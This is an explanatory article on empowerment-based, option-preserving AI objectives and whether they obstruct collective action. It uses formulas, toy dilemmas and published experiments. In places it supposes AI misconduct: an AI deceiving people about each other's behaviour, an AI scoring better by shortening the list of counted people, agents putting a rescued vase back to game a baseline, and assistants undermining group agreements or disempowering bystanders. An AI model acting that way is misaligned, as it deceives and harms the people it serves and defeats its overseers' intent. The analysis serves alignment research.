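# Protecting individual options at the cost of collective action

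## Option-preserving AI and the problem of acting together

An option-preserving AI is an AI system whose objective is to keep or enlarge what people can do, whatever their goals. For example, it keeps its user able to go to either the beach or the office, without trying to work out which the user prefers. Researchers have worked on versions of the idea since 2005, mostly for one machine and one person.

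Groups often get things done by restricting what their members can do. A town taxes its residents. Villages that fish the same lake agree on a closed season, and a boat that goes out anyway loses its licence. Each resident and each crew has fewer choices, but if the arrangement works, they all gain something none of them could have had alone. An AI that protects people's choices one person at a time may count the lost choices and overlook this shared benefit.

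### Why protect options instead of guessing goals

The obvious alternative to preserving options is to infer what a person wants and help her get it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. A robot operates four doors, A to D, and a person wants to go through C. The robot wrongly infers from her movement that she is heading for B, and opens that door. A robot that ignores her goal and considers only where she could go opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small for her, and D because D leads to the same place as C.

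They then simulated a person in the middle of a grid, surrounded on all four sides by blocks she could not move, and an assistant that could move the blocks but could not see where she wanted to go. When the assistant inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, she reached it in all 100 trials. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the candidates, and to 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. In the typical failure, the assistant left a block on the goal and the person waited beside it, which gave the assistant nothing more to learn from. An assistant that maximised the number of situations she could reach succeeded every time, though she took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 under correct goal inference. The case for preserving options therefore depends on the assistant not knowing the goal, since an assistant that knows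 it does better by helping her reach it.

This kind of ignorance may be hard to overcome. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that human preferences change and that nobody can determine them from behaviour, so an AI should protect the ability to pursue many possible goals. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from estimates of what a person wants, but recommends giving more weight to preserving her future options as confidence in those estimates drops. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the everyday intuition behind this in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

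The approach has also worked for real users. For *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The study was small, and each participant worked alone.

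### Options and bits

An option is an outcome that a person can bring about by her own choice, given how others behave. For example, a person who must leave a room has one option for each exit that leads to a different place. Four such exits give her four options, while a single exit gives her only one and therefore no choice.

Researchers usually measure this on a logarithmic scale, where *k* equally reliable options count as log₂ *k* bits. The room with one exit then has 0 bits, the room with two exits has 1 bit, and the room with four exits has 2 bits. This scale is convenient because the bits from separate choices add up. If she can also take either of two coats on her way out of the two-exit room, she has four combinations of coat and exit, which is 1 bit plus 1 bit, or 2 bits. The scale also treats the same restriction as a greater loss for someone with fewer options. Locking one of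 two exits removes 1 bit, while locking one of four removes about 0.4.

This definition counts a person's options "given how others behave", so it can leave out things that people can only do together. Suppose the room has one more door, so heavy that it opens only when two people push. If nobody else is pushing, that door is not among her options. It is not among the options of the man next to her either, as long as she is not pushing. Counting options person by person therefore gives the door no value, even though the two of them could leave through it together.

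### From one agent's control to the power of many people

Most of this work uses a measure called empowerment, which is older than its use in assistants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, noticed that sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account are all good because they let their owner do more. They defined empowerment as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later senses. It is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, had a robot maximise somebody else's empowerment. In one simulation, the robot's best position is in front of a laser that bars a person's way, because blocking the beam lets her pass. Du and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective and tested a simplified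 version with people playing a moon-landing game. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found a way to estimate empowerment in larger environments, including a cooperative cooking game. These assistance methods consider only a single human. Heitzig and Potham (2025) extended the approach to whole populations. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives an objective from explicit axioms that combines the power of many people over time and gives most weight to those who have least.

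Some of these researchers foresaw that preserving options could conflict with making commitments. Myers and colleagues note that a family that decides to have a child has far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct that decision to keep those options open. Salge and Polani come closer to the problem of acting together. They observe that human laws, such as environmental policy, restrict freedom in the short run to limit damage in the long run, and they conclude that their principle is best suited to short-term interactions.

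### Why groups fail to act

A collective action problem is a situation in which each person does better by not contributing, but all do worse if nobody contributes. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. (The prisoners came a little later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker.)

Ana's and Ben's households face a prisoner's dilemma over a shared irrigation channel that silts up. A day of digging takes 3 points from the household that does it, and the extra water gives each household 2 points. If both dig, each gains 4 points from the water and loses 3 from the work, for a net gain of 1. Each cell of the table lists Ana's result first and Ben's second.

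| | Ben digs | Ben stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana digs** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Ana stays at home** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben digs, Ana gets 2 by staying at home and only 1 by digging. If Ben stays at home, she gets 0 by staying at home and loses 1 by digging, so she does better at home whatever he does. Ben faces the same choice, so the channel stays silted and both get 0 when both could have had 1. Free-riding is enjoying what a group produces without contributing, as Ana would if she watered her field after Ben had dug. A defector is a person who breaks a group's rule or agreement, or who does not contribute.

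The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this gets worse as groups grow, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks. Say a repair to the channel costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to everyone together. Among five equal households, each one's share is 200, so any of them would gain even by paying for the whole repair. Among fifty, the share is 20, and no household will pay 100 to get 20. A large group also costs more to organise and has more trouble noticing who did not contribute. Olson concluded that large groups will provide too little of the goods they share unless members are forced to contribute, as with taxes or compulsory union dues, or contributors receive a separate benefit that others don't, such as insurance for union members.

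For some goods, each person's benefit does not shrink as the group grows. A lighthouse, for example, serves the thousandth ship as well as the first. But each captain would still rather that another paid for it, and that preference is enough for the collective action problem to remain.

An option-preserving AI would treat Olson's two remedies very differently. It has no reason to object to insurance for members, which adds an option and removes none, but it does have reason to object to coercion, which works by removing a choice or penalizing it.

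### The charge

Suppose Ana and Ben sign a contract that makes it impossible for either of them to stay at home on digging day. (A fine would be a softer case, since it would leave the choice in place and raise its price.) Both now dig, and each comes out 1 ahead. Before the contract, each household could dig or not dig, which is 1 bit. Now each can only dig, which is 0 bits. The contract gives them the outcome in which both dig. As with the heavy door, neither could bring this about alone while the other stayed at home. The option count includes the two lost bits but not this gain.

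The charge against option-preserving AI is that it may prevent groups from acting, because a group acts by ruling out some of its members' choices and the AI protects all of them.

The argument has weaknesses. Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for years often dig without any contract, so a group does not always need to rule out options to act together. The AI may also look beyond the day of the digging. A household with water can plant crops that a household without it cannot, and if the AI counts those later choices, they may outweigh the lost bit. A designer could also have the AI count what Ana and Ben can do together as well as what each can do alone.

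Heitzig and Potham's objective is the easiest actual proposal to check the charge against, because they set out its axioms. One axiom, which they call individualism, makes the total depend only on each individual's power. Another result protects a person's last bit of power fairly strongly. If the parameter that governs this protection is 3, one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to seven others who have 1 bit each. A binding contract like the one Ana and Ben signed conflicts with this protection, at least over a short horizon.

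But parts of the same paper support a defence of the approach. A footnote offers an alternative definition of power that would apply to any group of people, based on the goals the group can reach collectively. Heitzig and Potham also expect their AI to follow social norms that help most people reach their goals, because people plan around what they expect others to do. In dilemmas like the one above, they think the AI might even give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if accurate ones lowered everyone's power. Deception would be an uncomfortable way to get the channel dug, but it would promote cooperation rather than protect free-riders. They present both expectations as hypotheses without formal analysis, and they say they did not investigate how one person can affect another's power, which is central to collective action problems.

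### Three claims of different strength

The charge can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that the AI fails to help the group. Ana and Ben each have an assistant that keeps their choices open, and the channel stays as silted as it would have been with no AI. The AI makes nobody worse off, but it doesn't help with a problem that people may have hoped it would solve. Heitzig and Potham's intuition is that their AI would do better, by sharing information and moderating conflicts. Comparing groups that have the AI with similar groups that do not would settle the matter.

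The claim that the AI actively resists the group is much stronger. Such an AI would advise Ana against signing, look for a loophole for Ben, or refuse to operate the gate that cuts off a defector's water. To do this, it would need the means to interfere, and it would have to judge the contract against the situation before anyone signed. An AI that treated the contract as already in force might instead protect Ana from Ben's breach. Establishing resistance would require evidence that the AI's own actions made agreement or enforcement harder; a low score for the group would not be enough.

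The nearest experiment, reported in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), concerns a different failure. It placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated worlds with movable boxes, and trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds. The assistant had no aim of harming anyone, but its objective did not include the bystander. This makes it plausible that Ana's personal assistant would serve her at Ben's expense. The experiment did not test an assistant whose objective covered both people, or people who were trying to reach an agreement.

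The broadest claim is that option-preserving AI makes existing institutions unworkable, and this could be true even if no AI ever blocked a decision. A water association with fifty members survives because most of them pay their dues, and they pay partly because they expect the others to pay and expect trouble if they don't. If every member had an assistant that was good at preserving options, each assistant would find its user a lawful exemption or a way to postpone payment. No single exemption would do much damage, but once members noticed that dues had become optional in practice, everyone would have less reason to pay, including those who never asked for an exemption. A trial with one assistant and one user cannot detect this, because the effect depends on how many people have such assistants and on what they come to expect of each other. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel,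 Manzini and colleagues, 2024) warns in general terms that coordination failures around widely used assistants could produce collective action problems. It also suggests that cooperative assistants might find common ground that people had been unable to reach, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

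## Writing down whose options count, for how long and against what baseline

A designer must write down exactly what the AI counts before anyone can check these claims against a real design. "Keep people's options open" leaves at least four things unspecified: whose options count, how far ahead the AI looks, what situation it compares them with, and how it expects everyone else to behave. Published measures differ on these points.

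### Empowerment, possible and actual

Suppose Ana has a lever that opens or shuts the gate to her field, so that the field ends the day wet or dry. Empowerment measures how far her action, *A*, determines the resulting state of the field, *S*. It rests on entropy, *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The information that her action carries into the result is the uncertainty about the field minus the uncertainty left for someone who knows what she did:

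MI(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Klyubin and colleagues take the largest value this can have, whatever mixture of actions she might choose. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, here the channel from action to result:

Empowerment = max over p(A) of MI(A; S), where p(A) is how often she takes each action

If the lever always works, Ana has 1 bit. If it does the opposite of what she intended one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. If it does the opposite half the time, she has 0, because the field no longer depends on her. When nothing is random, the formula reduces to log₂ of her option count, the number of states she can reach.

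The maximum concerns what Ana could do, and an AI usually has data only on what she does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore uses "effective empowerment", which is the same information computed under people's actual behaviour:

Effective empowerment = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ MI(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and S⁺ is the state at a randomly drawn later time, with near times more likely than distant ones. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later terms less weight.

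The two versions give different results for people with settled habits. If Ana opens a perfect gate nine days in ten, her action carries 0.47 bits into that day's result instead of 1. If she opens it every day, her action carries 0 bits, although she could shut it whenever she liked. A neighbour who always keeps her word would also score 0 on the choice of whether to keep it.

### Penalties for closing off options

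Other designs give the AI an ordinary task and subtract a penalty for options it closes off along the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the common form:

Reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The weight β says how much the penalty matters, and d measures how far the current state has moved from the baseline. Several versions of d use reachability, R(x; y), which is 1 if the AI can get from state x to state y at once and for certain, and lower if the trip takes time or may fail. The simplest is 1 − R(current; baseline), which asks whether the AI can get back. It hits its maximum after any irreversible step, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the losses over all states:

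d = average over states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

If the AI could reach all ten possible states from the baseline and can now reach only seven, the penalty is 0.3, ignoring travel time. Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of arbitrary scoring rules, and compares the best score V that the AI could obtain under each:

d = average over scoring rules r of |Vᵣ(baseline) − Vᵣ(current)|

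If one best score falls from 5 to 3 and another rises from 2 to 4, the penalty is 2, because this version penalises gains as well as losses. Counting only losses would make it 1.

Both penalties measure what the AI itself can reach or obtain, not the options people have. Either may make an AI cautious, but if the AI locks Ana out of the pump house and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability gives a penalty close to 0.

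### From one person's goals to everyone's long-term power

Heitzig and Potham start from goals. A goal is a set of states in which some condition holds, such as "Ana's field is wet". For each person *h* and goal *g*, they compute a goal-attainment capability, C:

C = 1 if the goal already holds; otherwise C = γₕ × the expected value of C at the next step

C is 0 if everything ends with Ana's goal unmet, so it is the probability that she attains the goal if she pursues it, discounted for delay. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal she is sure to attain in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. The AI needs a model of what Ana would do if she wanted a wet field, but it doesn't need to know whether she wants one.

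Individual power adds up the capabilities over all her possible goals:

Iₕ = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over goals g

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, so that reliable control counts for more than a gamble. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. If Ana can have the field wet or dry for certain, she has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she succeeds nine times in ten either way, she has log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70 bits. If chance alone decides, she has log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit, the mirror image of full control. This symmetry is one of their reasons for choosing 2, and it seems a matter of taste as much as proof. (These examples count only final outcomes. The full definition requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy some goal, which keeps a person's power from falling below 0.)

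The next step combines everybody's power at one moment into a present aggregate:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ Iₕ), summed over people h

With ξ = 1, P is 1 when Ana and Ben have 2 bits each. If Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 1, P falls to 0.68, although their total is still 4 bits. A larger ξ gives even more weight to whoever has least, and so protects a person's last bit.

Long-term power, L, then runs over the present moment and all later ones:

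L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γᵣ^(u−t) 2^(−η P(sᵤ)))^ρ, summed over times u from now (t) onward

The discount γᵣ sets the weight given to later power. The parameter η penalises an uneven path. For example, with γᵣ close to 1 and η = ρ = 1, two seasons at P = 1 give L = 0, while a season at P = 0 followed by one at P = 2 gives L = −0.32. A larger ρ makes the AI more averse to uncertainty about which path will occur.

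A last parameter, βᵣ, controls how strictly the AI follows the result. The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is a cautious average of the long-term power the action leads to. An action worth one bit more than another is twice as likely at βᵣ = 1 and 32 times as likely at βᵣ = 5. Heitzig and Potham keep βᵣ finite because their metric almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power, and full maximisation might damage those aspects.

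Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the formula in 2025, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1, βᵣ = 5 and discounts of 0.99. In all five training runs, a robot in a small grid world learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way, without guessing where the person wanted to go. The grid had only one person, so the test could not show how the formula trades one person's power against another's.

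### Only individuals enter the total

The individualism axiom matters more for collective action than any of the parameters. If each villager's individual power is the same in two situations, P must be the same in both, even if the village can build a dam together in only one of them.

The axiom is attractive because it stops a designer from crediting "the village" with a power that no villager feels. A group's abilities can still enter indirectly, by raising what its members can attain, but they may enter with the wrong sign.

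Suppose five villagers decide by majority vote whether to build a dam this year, and the AI expects each of the other four to vote either way with equal probability. Ana needs at least two of them to vote with her, so she gets whichever outcome she wants with probability 11/16. With ζ = 2, her power over the dam is log₂(2 × (11/16)²), or about −0.08 bits. Now suppose the village has no means of building a dam. Ana is certain to get "no dam" if she wants it and can never get "dam", so her power is log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. She therefore scores slightly higher when the village cannot build a dam than when it can vote to build one. With three voters, the vote would give her the higher score, at 0.17 bits, but each member's score approaches −1 as the electorate grows.

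The example stops at the vote, and the water behind the dam might give everyone enough new options to reverse the result. Even so, it shows that a designer cannot assume individual scores will reflect what the group can do.

### Whose options, and options for what

Anyone missing from the list of people whose options count has no weight. If the list contains only the fifty members of a water association, the AI can dry out the farms downstream without changing its score.

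The score P also depends on how many people are on the list. With 1 bit each, two people give P = 0 and four give P = −1, because each additional person adds a term for the power they lack. An AI that could influence who is on the list could therefore raise its score by shortening it. A designer can prevent this by fixing the list in advance and keeping people on it if they leave or die. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population ethics and who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings.

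Defining the measure also requires deciding which outcomes are worth counting. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case in which a robot chooses between two interfaces for a person with four possible goals. The first interface gives her seven switches unrelated to her goals and blocks all four goals. Over three steps, with eight possible moves in each, she has 9 bits of empowerment but can attain nothing she might want. The second freezes the switches and lets her attain any of the four goals, but gives her only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first interface.

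Individual power avoids this mistake if the list of goals is sensible, but the list can introduce a different distortion. If it has a hundred entries about the layout of Ana's garden and one about a clean lake, and she can attain them all, losing the lake reduces her power by 0.014 bits. With one entry for each, the same loss reduces it by 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem, and suggest making every possible state a goal so that nobody has to write a list. The result then depends on how finely the AI's model of the world describes each thing, so a garden described in detail can still count for far more than a lake described coarsely.

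### How far ahead

Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every square of a 10 × 10 maze. With a horizon of one step, only adjacent walls matter, so a tiny room can score as well as an open field. With five steps, the scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 reachable squares to 46. With 100 steps, every square can be reached from every other and all score 6.6 bits, so a very long horizon can hide the difference between a good position and a bad one.

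A discount reduces the weight of later outcomes gradually instead of cutting them off at a horizon. Its effect can't be judged unless the designer states how long a step lasts. At 0.99 per step, an outcome a year away keeps 89% of its weight if a step is a month, but about 2.5% if a step is a day, so next year's harvest barely counts against today's digging. Heitzig and Potham's measure requires two discounts, γₕ for how long a person's goals may take and γᵣ for how far ahead the AI counts her power.

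### Compared with what

A designer who penalises lost options has to choose a baseline to measure the loss against. The obvious choice, the situation at the start, can give an AI a reason to prevent other people's irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, and the dish was not in its way. But eating is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt. An AI with this baseline would have the same reason to interfere when Ana and Ben are about to sign a contract that they cannot undo.

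Comparing the present with what would have happened if the AI had never acted removes that incentive, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it creates another. In a second environment, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The agent then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent, and every step with an intact vase counted as a deviation. Similarly, an AI paid to broker a water agreement that the village would not otherwise have reached could gain by letting the agreement collapse after the payment.

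Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing the present with what would have happened if the AI had skipped only its latest action, and projecting both situations forward to catch delayed effects. Combined with relative reachability, this method avoided both kinds of behaviour.

The comparison still depends on what "doing nothing" means. One definition is an action equivalent to switching the agent off for one step. That is harmless for a robot crossing a room, but if an AI opens a village's water gates every morning, switching it off for a day leaves everybody without water. Withholding water from one defector then takes nothing away from him compared with that baseline, although it does compared with the usual schedule.

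### What the AI expects of other people

In the example of Ana, Ben and the silted channel, Ana's score depends on how the AI models Ben, even if nothing about her or the channel changes. Two of the possible outcomes are that both dig and that nobody does. If the AI models Ben as doing whatever Ana does, she can bring about either outcome and has 1 bit. If it models him as always staying at home, she can bring about only the second and has 0 bits. If it models him as tossing a coin, she has an even chance of bringing about whichever one she chooses and scores −1.

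In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure, the model averages over everything the other people might want, and it can include habits and social norms. An established custom of digging together therefore raises Ana's power. An agreement that nobody has made yet raises her power only if the model predicts that people would keep it.

The 2025 version also separates what Ana believes about Ben from what the AI predicts. She acts on her belief, but her success depends on what he does, so correcting a false belief can increase her power. This version also assumes Ana expects the worst that the AI has not ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to make commitments.

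### A user, a bystander and some boxes

Yang and colleagues' experiment shows how much these choices matter once there are two people. They measure bystander disempowerment as a difference:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment, discounted over time and summed over an episode. If D is above 0, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander, however small the loss.

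The theorem concerns actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, and the resulting losses exceed everything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander ends up disempowered. This result is little more than adding up gains and losses, but it shows why a reviewer should check how often the assistant makes such trades, not merely whether the environment allows them.

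They then generated 400 random layouts of walls, boxes and starting positions on a 5 × 5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. For each kind, they compared a version trained to maximise the user's empowerment with one trained to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

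| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a clear difference only for the two more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze him to remove it. The other assistant computed the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for his movements and had less reason to stop them. This assumption, probably made for convenience, may have protected him.

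The baseline, an assistant that acts at random, also affects the rates. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is because moving it would not help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering the bystander. If the baseline were an assistant that stood still, the trained one would probably count as doing him no harm.

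The horizon is only three moves. The definition refers to people's actual behaviour, but the estimation procedure has everyone, including the assistant, move at random. The scores therefore depend more on where the boxes are than on what the trained assistant would do next.

The percentages show that protecting one person's options can reduce another's, but they are not estimates of how often this would happen in an office or a hospital, particularly since the generator is designed to start the user hemmed in by boxes.

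They are not evidence about a group's ability to act, because no goal in the grid requires both people. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, but that objective still counts each person's empowerment separately.

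## Testing whether individual control and group control conflict

Testing whether AI that protects individual options does so at the cost of collective action requires a setting in which many agents affect each other, a measure of each agent's control, and a separate measure of what the group does. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) built such a setting in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They extended empowerment from one agent to many and calculated it for simulated flocks of up to 125 agents.

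### Other people's actions as noise

An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its future. When there are several agents, each agent's actions also affect the others' futures. If Ana steers a boat, her future course depends on both her rudder and the wake of Ben's boat. Shah and colleagues treat the influence of an agent's own actions as signal and the influence of other agents' actions as noise. Engineers call this arrangement an interference channel.

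For an agent that senses a single number, such as its heading, the formula is short:

Empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + I))

S is how strongly the agent's own actions affect its future, N is background noise, and I is how strongly everybody else's actions affect that future. If S is 3, N is 1 and nobody else is near, the agent has ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. A neighbour who adds 2 units of interference reduces this to half a bit.

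To find these strengths, Shah and colleagues first predict where the whole system would go if no agent acted. They then calculate how a small change in each agent's actions would affect every agent's future. With 125 agents, this gives a 125 × 125 grid of influences, in which the diagonal entries are the signals and the rest are interference. They also limit each agent's power, because with unlimited power an agent could drown out any noise.

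The next step is to find how each agent would divide its power budget among the ways it can affect its future, some of which may be noisier than others. The best division is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a tank whose floor is higher where there is more noise. The least noisy options get the most power, and the noisiest may get none. But each agent's power adds noise for the others, so the noise they face changes whenever that agent reallocates its power. Iterative water-filling repeats the procedure, agent by agent, until no allocation changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own score by changing only its own choice.

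The procedure does not always reach an equilibrium. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) gives conditions under which it reaches a single equilibrium from any starting point. Roughly, interference must be weak compared with each agent's own signal. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009) constructs a case that violates these conditions, with three transmitters in a triangle that each disturb the next one's receiver. An equilibrium exists in which each transmitter puts two thirds of its power into the quieter of two frequency bands, but the procedure never reaches it, and the transmitters keep switching between the bands. Anyone who uses this method should therefore check that the numbers have stopped changing.

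After the scores are calculated, each agent takes the action that most raises its own empowerment, and the calculation starts again from the new state. Shah and colleagues call this the egoistic policy. Under their altruistic policy, an agent raises the empowerment of one other agent that the experimenter chooses.

The computation for each round grows with the square of the number of agents, which would make the test impractical for very large groups if every agent affected every other. But in the flock, the average influence between two agents fell about 700-fold from the nearest range of distances to the next. The test could therefore leave out most of the grid, so it looks practical for larger groups whose members mainly affect their neighbours.

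### A flock in two streams

The flock is based on the Vicsek model, a standard physical model from 1995 in which agents move at constant speed and turn towards their neighbours' heading. Shah and colleagues gave each agent some control over its turning and measured its empowerment over its own heading.

They measured the group's alignment with the order parameter, the length of the average heading when each heading is an arrow of length 1. If all 125 agents fly east, it is 1. If 100 fly east and 25 fly west, it is 0.6. It is close to 0 if the headings are random or if the flock splits evenly into two groups flying in opposite directions.

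Under ordinary alignment, the order parameter quickly rose towards 1 while average empowerment steadily fell. When the agents maximised their own empowerment instead, average empowerment stayed much higher and the order parameter stayed near 0. These agents first formed loose filaments and then settled into a band with two streams moving in opposite directions.

The alignment rule may explain much of this. If an agent's neighbours all face the same way as it does, their pull undoes any small turn it makes. If they face the opposite way, the same pull amplifies a small turn into a large change of heading. Shah and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their result for a flock of 100 with a single leader, in which the leader maximised its own empowerment and the other 99 agents maximised the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose, and it ended up flying against the rest, who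 aligned with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction.

These experiments show that individual control can conflict with agreement on a common direction. It is less clear whether it conflicts with group power. An aligned flock has one heading, but nobody tested whether it could choose a different one, and the followers in the second flock were highly aligned while serving only their leader. Measuring what a group can bring about requires measures other than alignment, because a designer who relied on alignment would rate the second flock as capable.

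The result also depends on which options the agents count. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated agents that had a crude retina, looked four steps ahead and chose the move leading to the largest number of different views. These agents also kept their options open, but a group of 50 flew together with an order parameter of about 0.98, although they had no alignment rule. An agent that stays close to its neighbours can change what it sees with small movements, and a cohesive, aligned flock makes this easy for every agent. The two models also differ in other ways, including whether they have a built-in alignment rule, so the contrast can't be attributed to the choice of options alone. The flocking result still refutes the general claim that agents who maximise their own options will always go separate ways.

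Other agents can also increase an individual's control. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) placed agents on a grid where each could sense how crowded its surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at a moderate density. In an almost empty grid, an agent had little to influence and sense, and in a packed one it could hardly move. In a smaller experiment, two agents gained empowerment only if they could get in each other's way and also sense something about each other's position. A model that treats all other agents as noise leaves out this benefit.

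### When one agent is stronger

Shah and colleagues also tested two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could apply a turning force, or torque, at the hinge of its own pendulum, and its empowerment measured its control over that pendulum's angle. The upright position is good for control because a small push there has a large effect.

When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright, stayed there, and held the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright, though each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated a weak partner. Below a torque of about 0.5, no egoistic agent stood up. When the right-hand agent instead worked to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left one stood up over a much larger range of strengths, including some at which it could not have stood up alone. A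 stronger helper extended that range further.

Of these agents, the altruistic pendulum is the most like an AI assistant, and it shows that empowering one individual can produce an outcome that the individual could not reach alone. But the helper had only one beneficiary, so the experiment did not test what a helper would do if two people needed it in incompatible positions.

### A dilemma in two frequency bands

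None of these experiments shows a collective action problem, because none tests whether all the agents would have had more control if all had held back. Telecommunications engineers had tested this years earlier in the same kind of game. *Game theoretic aspects of distributed spectral coordination with application to DSL networks* (Laufer, Leshem and Messer, 2006) studied broadband over telephone lines, where the signal in one copper pair leaks into its neighbours.

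Suppose Ana's and Ben's lines run side by side and can use two frequency bands. Each line has 1 unit of power to divide between the bands, and each band has 0.1 units of noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. The crosstalk, *h*, is 0.5, so half the power either of them puts into a band reaches the other's receiver as interference. They can restrain themselves by keeping to one band each, or divide their power over both bands by water-filling.

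If both keep to their own band, they don't interfere with each other, and each gets ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.1) = 1.73 bits per use.

Now suppose only Ana uses both bands. Her own band has no interference and Ben's has 0.5 units, so water-filling puts 0.75 of her power in her band and 0.25 in his. She gets ½ log₂(1 + 0.75/0.1) + ½ log₂(1 + 0.25/0.6) = 1.79 bits. Ben receives 0.125 units of interference, so his rate drops to ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.225) = 1.22 bits.

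If Ana and Ben both use both bands, each puts half their power in each band and receives 0.25 units of interference there, which gives log₂(1 + 0.5/0.35) = 1.28 bits. The table lists Ana's bits first and Ben's second.

| | Ben keeps to his band | Ben uses both bands |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps to her band** | 1.73, 1.73 | 1.22, 1.79 |
| **Ana uses both bands** | 1.79, 1.22 | 1.28, 1.28 |

This case has the same structure as the silted channel, with using both bands in place of staying at home. Both get 1.28 bits when both could have had 1.73, which is equivalent to each having about 2.4 equally reliable options instead of 3.3. The loss is in individual control, so even someone who cares only about individual control has a reason to want an agreement.

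Iterative water-filling leads to this outcome. If both start with restraint and then adjust simultaneously, each falls from 1.73 bits to 1.36 in the first round and 1.30 in the second, before settling at 1.28. Each adjustment is the best reply to what the other did in the previous round. In this game, each round multiplies the distance from an even division of power by *h*, so the procedure converges for any crosstalk below 1, whether or not the result is good for anyone.

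### Why the dilemma needs middling crosstalk

Laufer and colleagues derived the exact range in which these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, it runs from about 0.23 to 0.55. The next table shows one value below the range, one inside and one above.

| Crosstalk *h* | Exploiting a restrained neighbour | Both restrained | Both using both bands | Being exploited |
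|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 2.12 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.73 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

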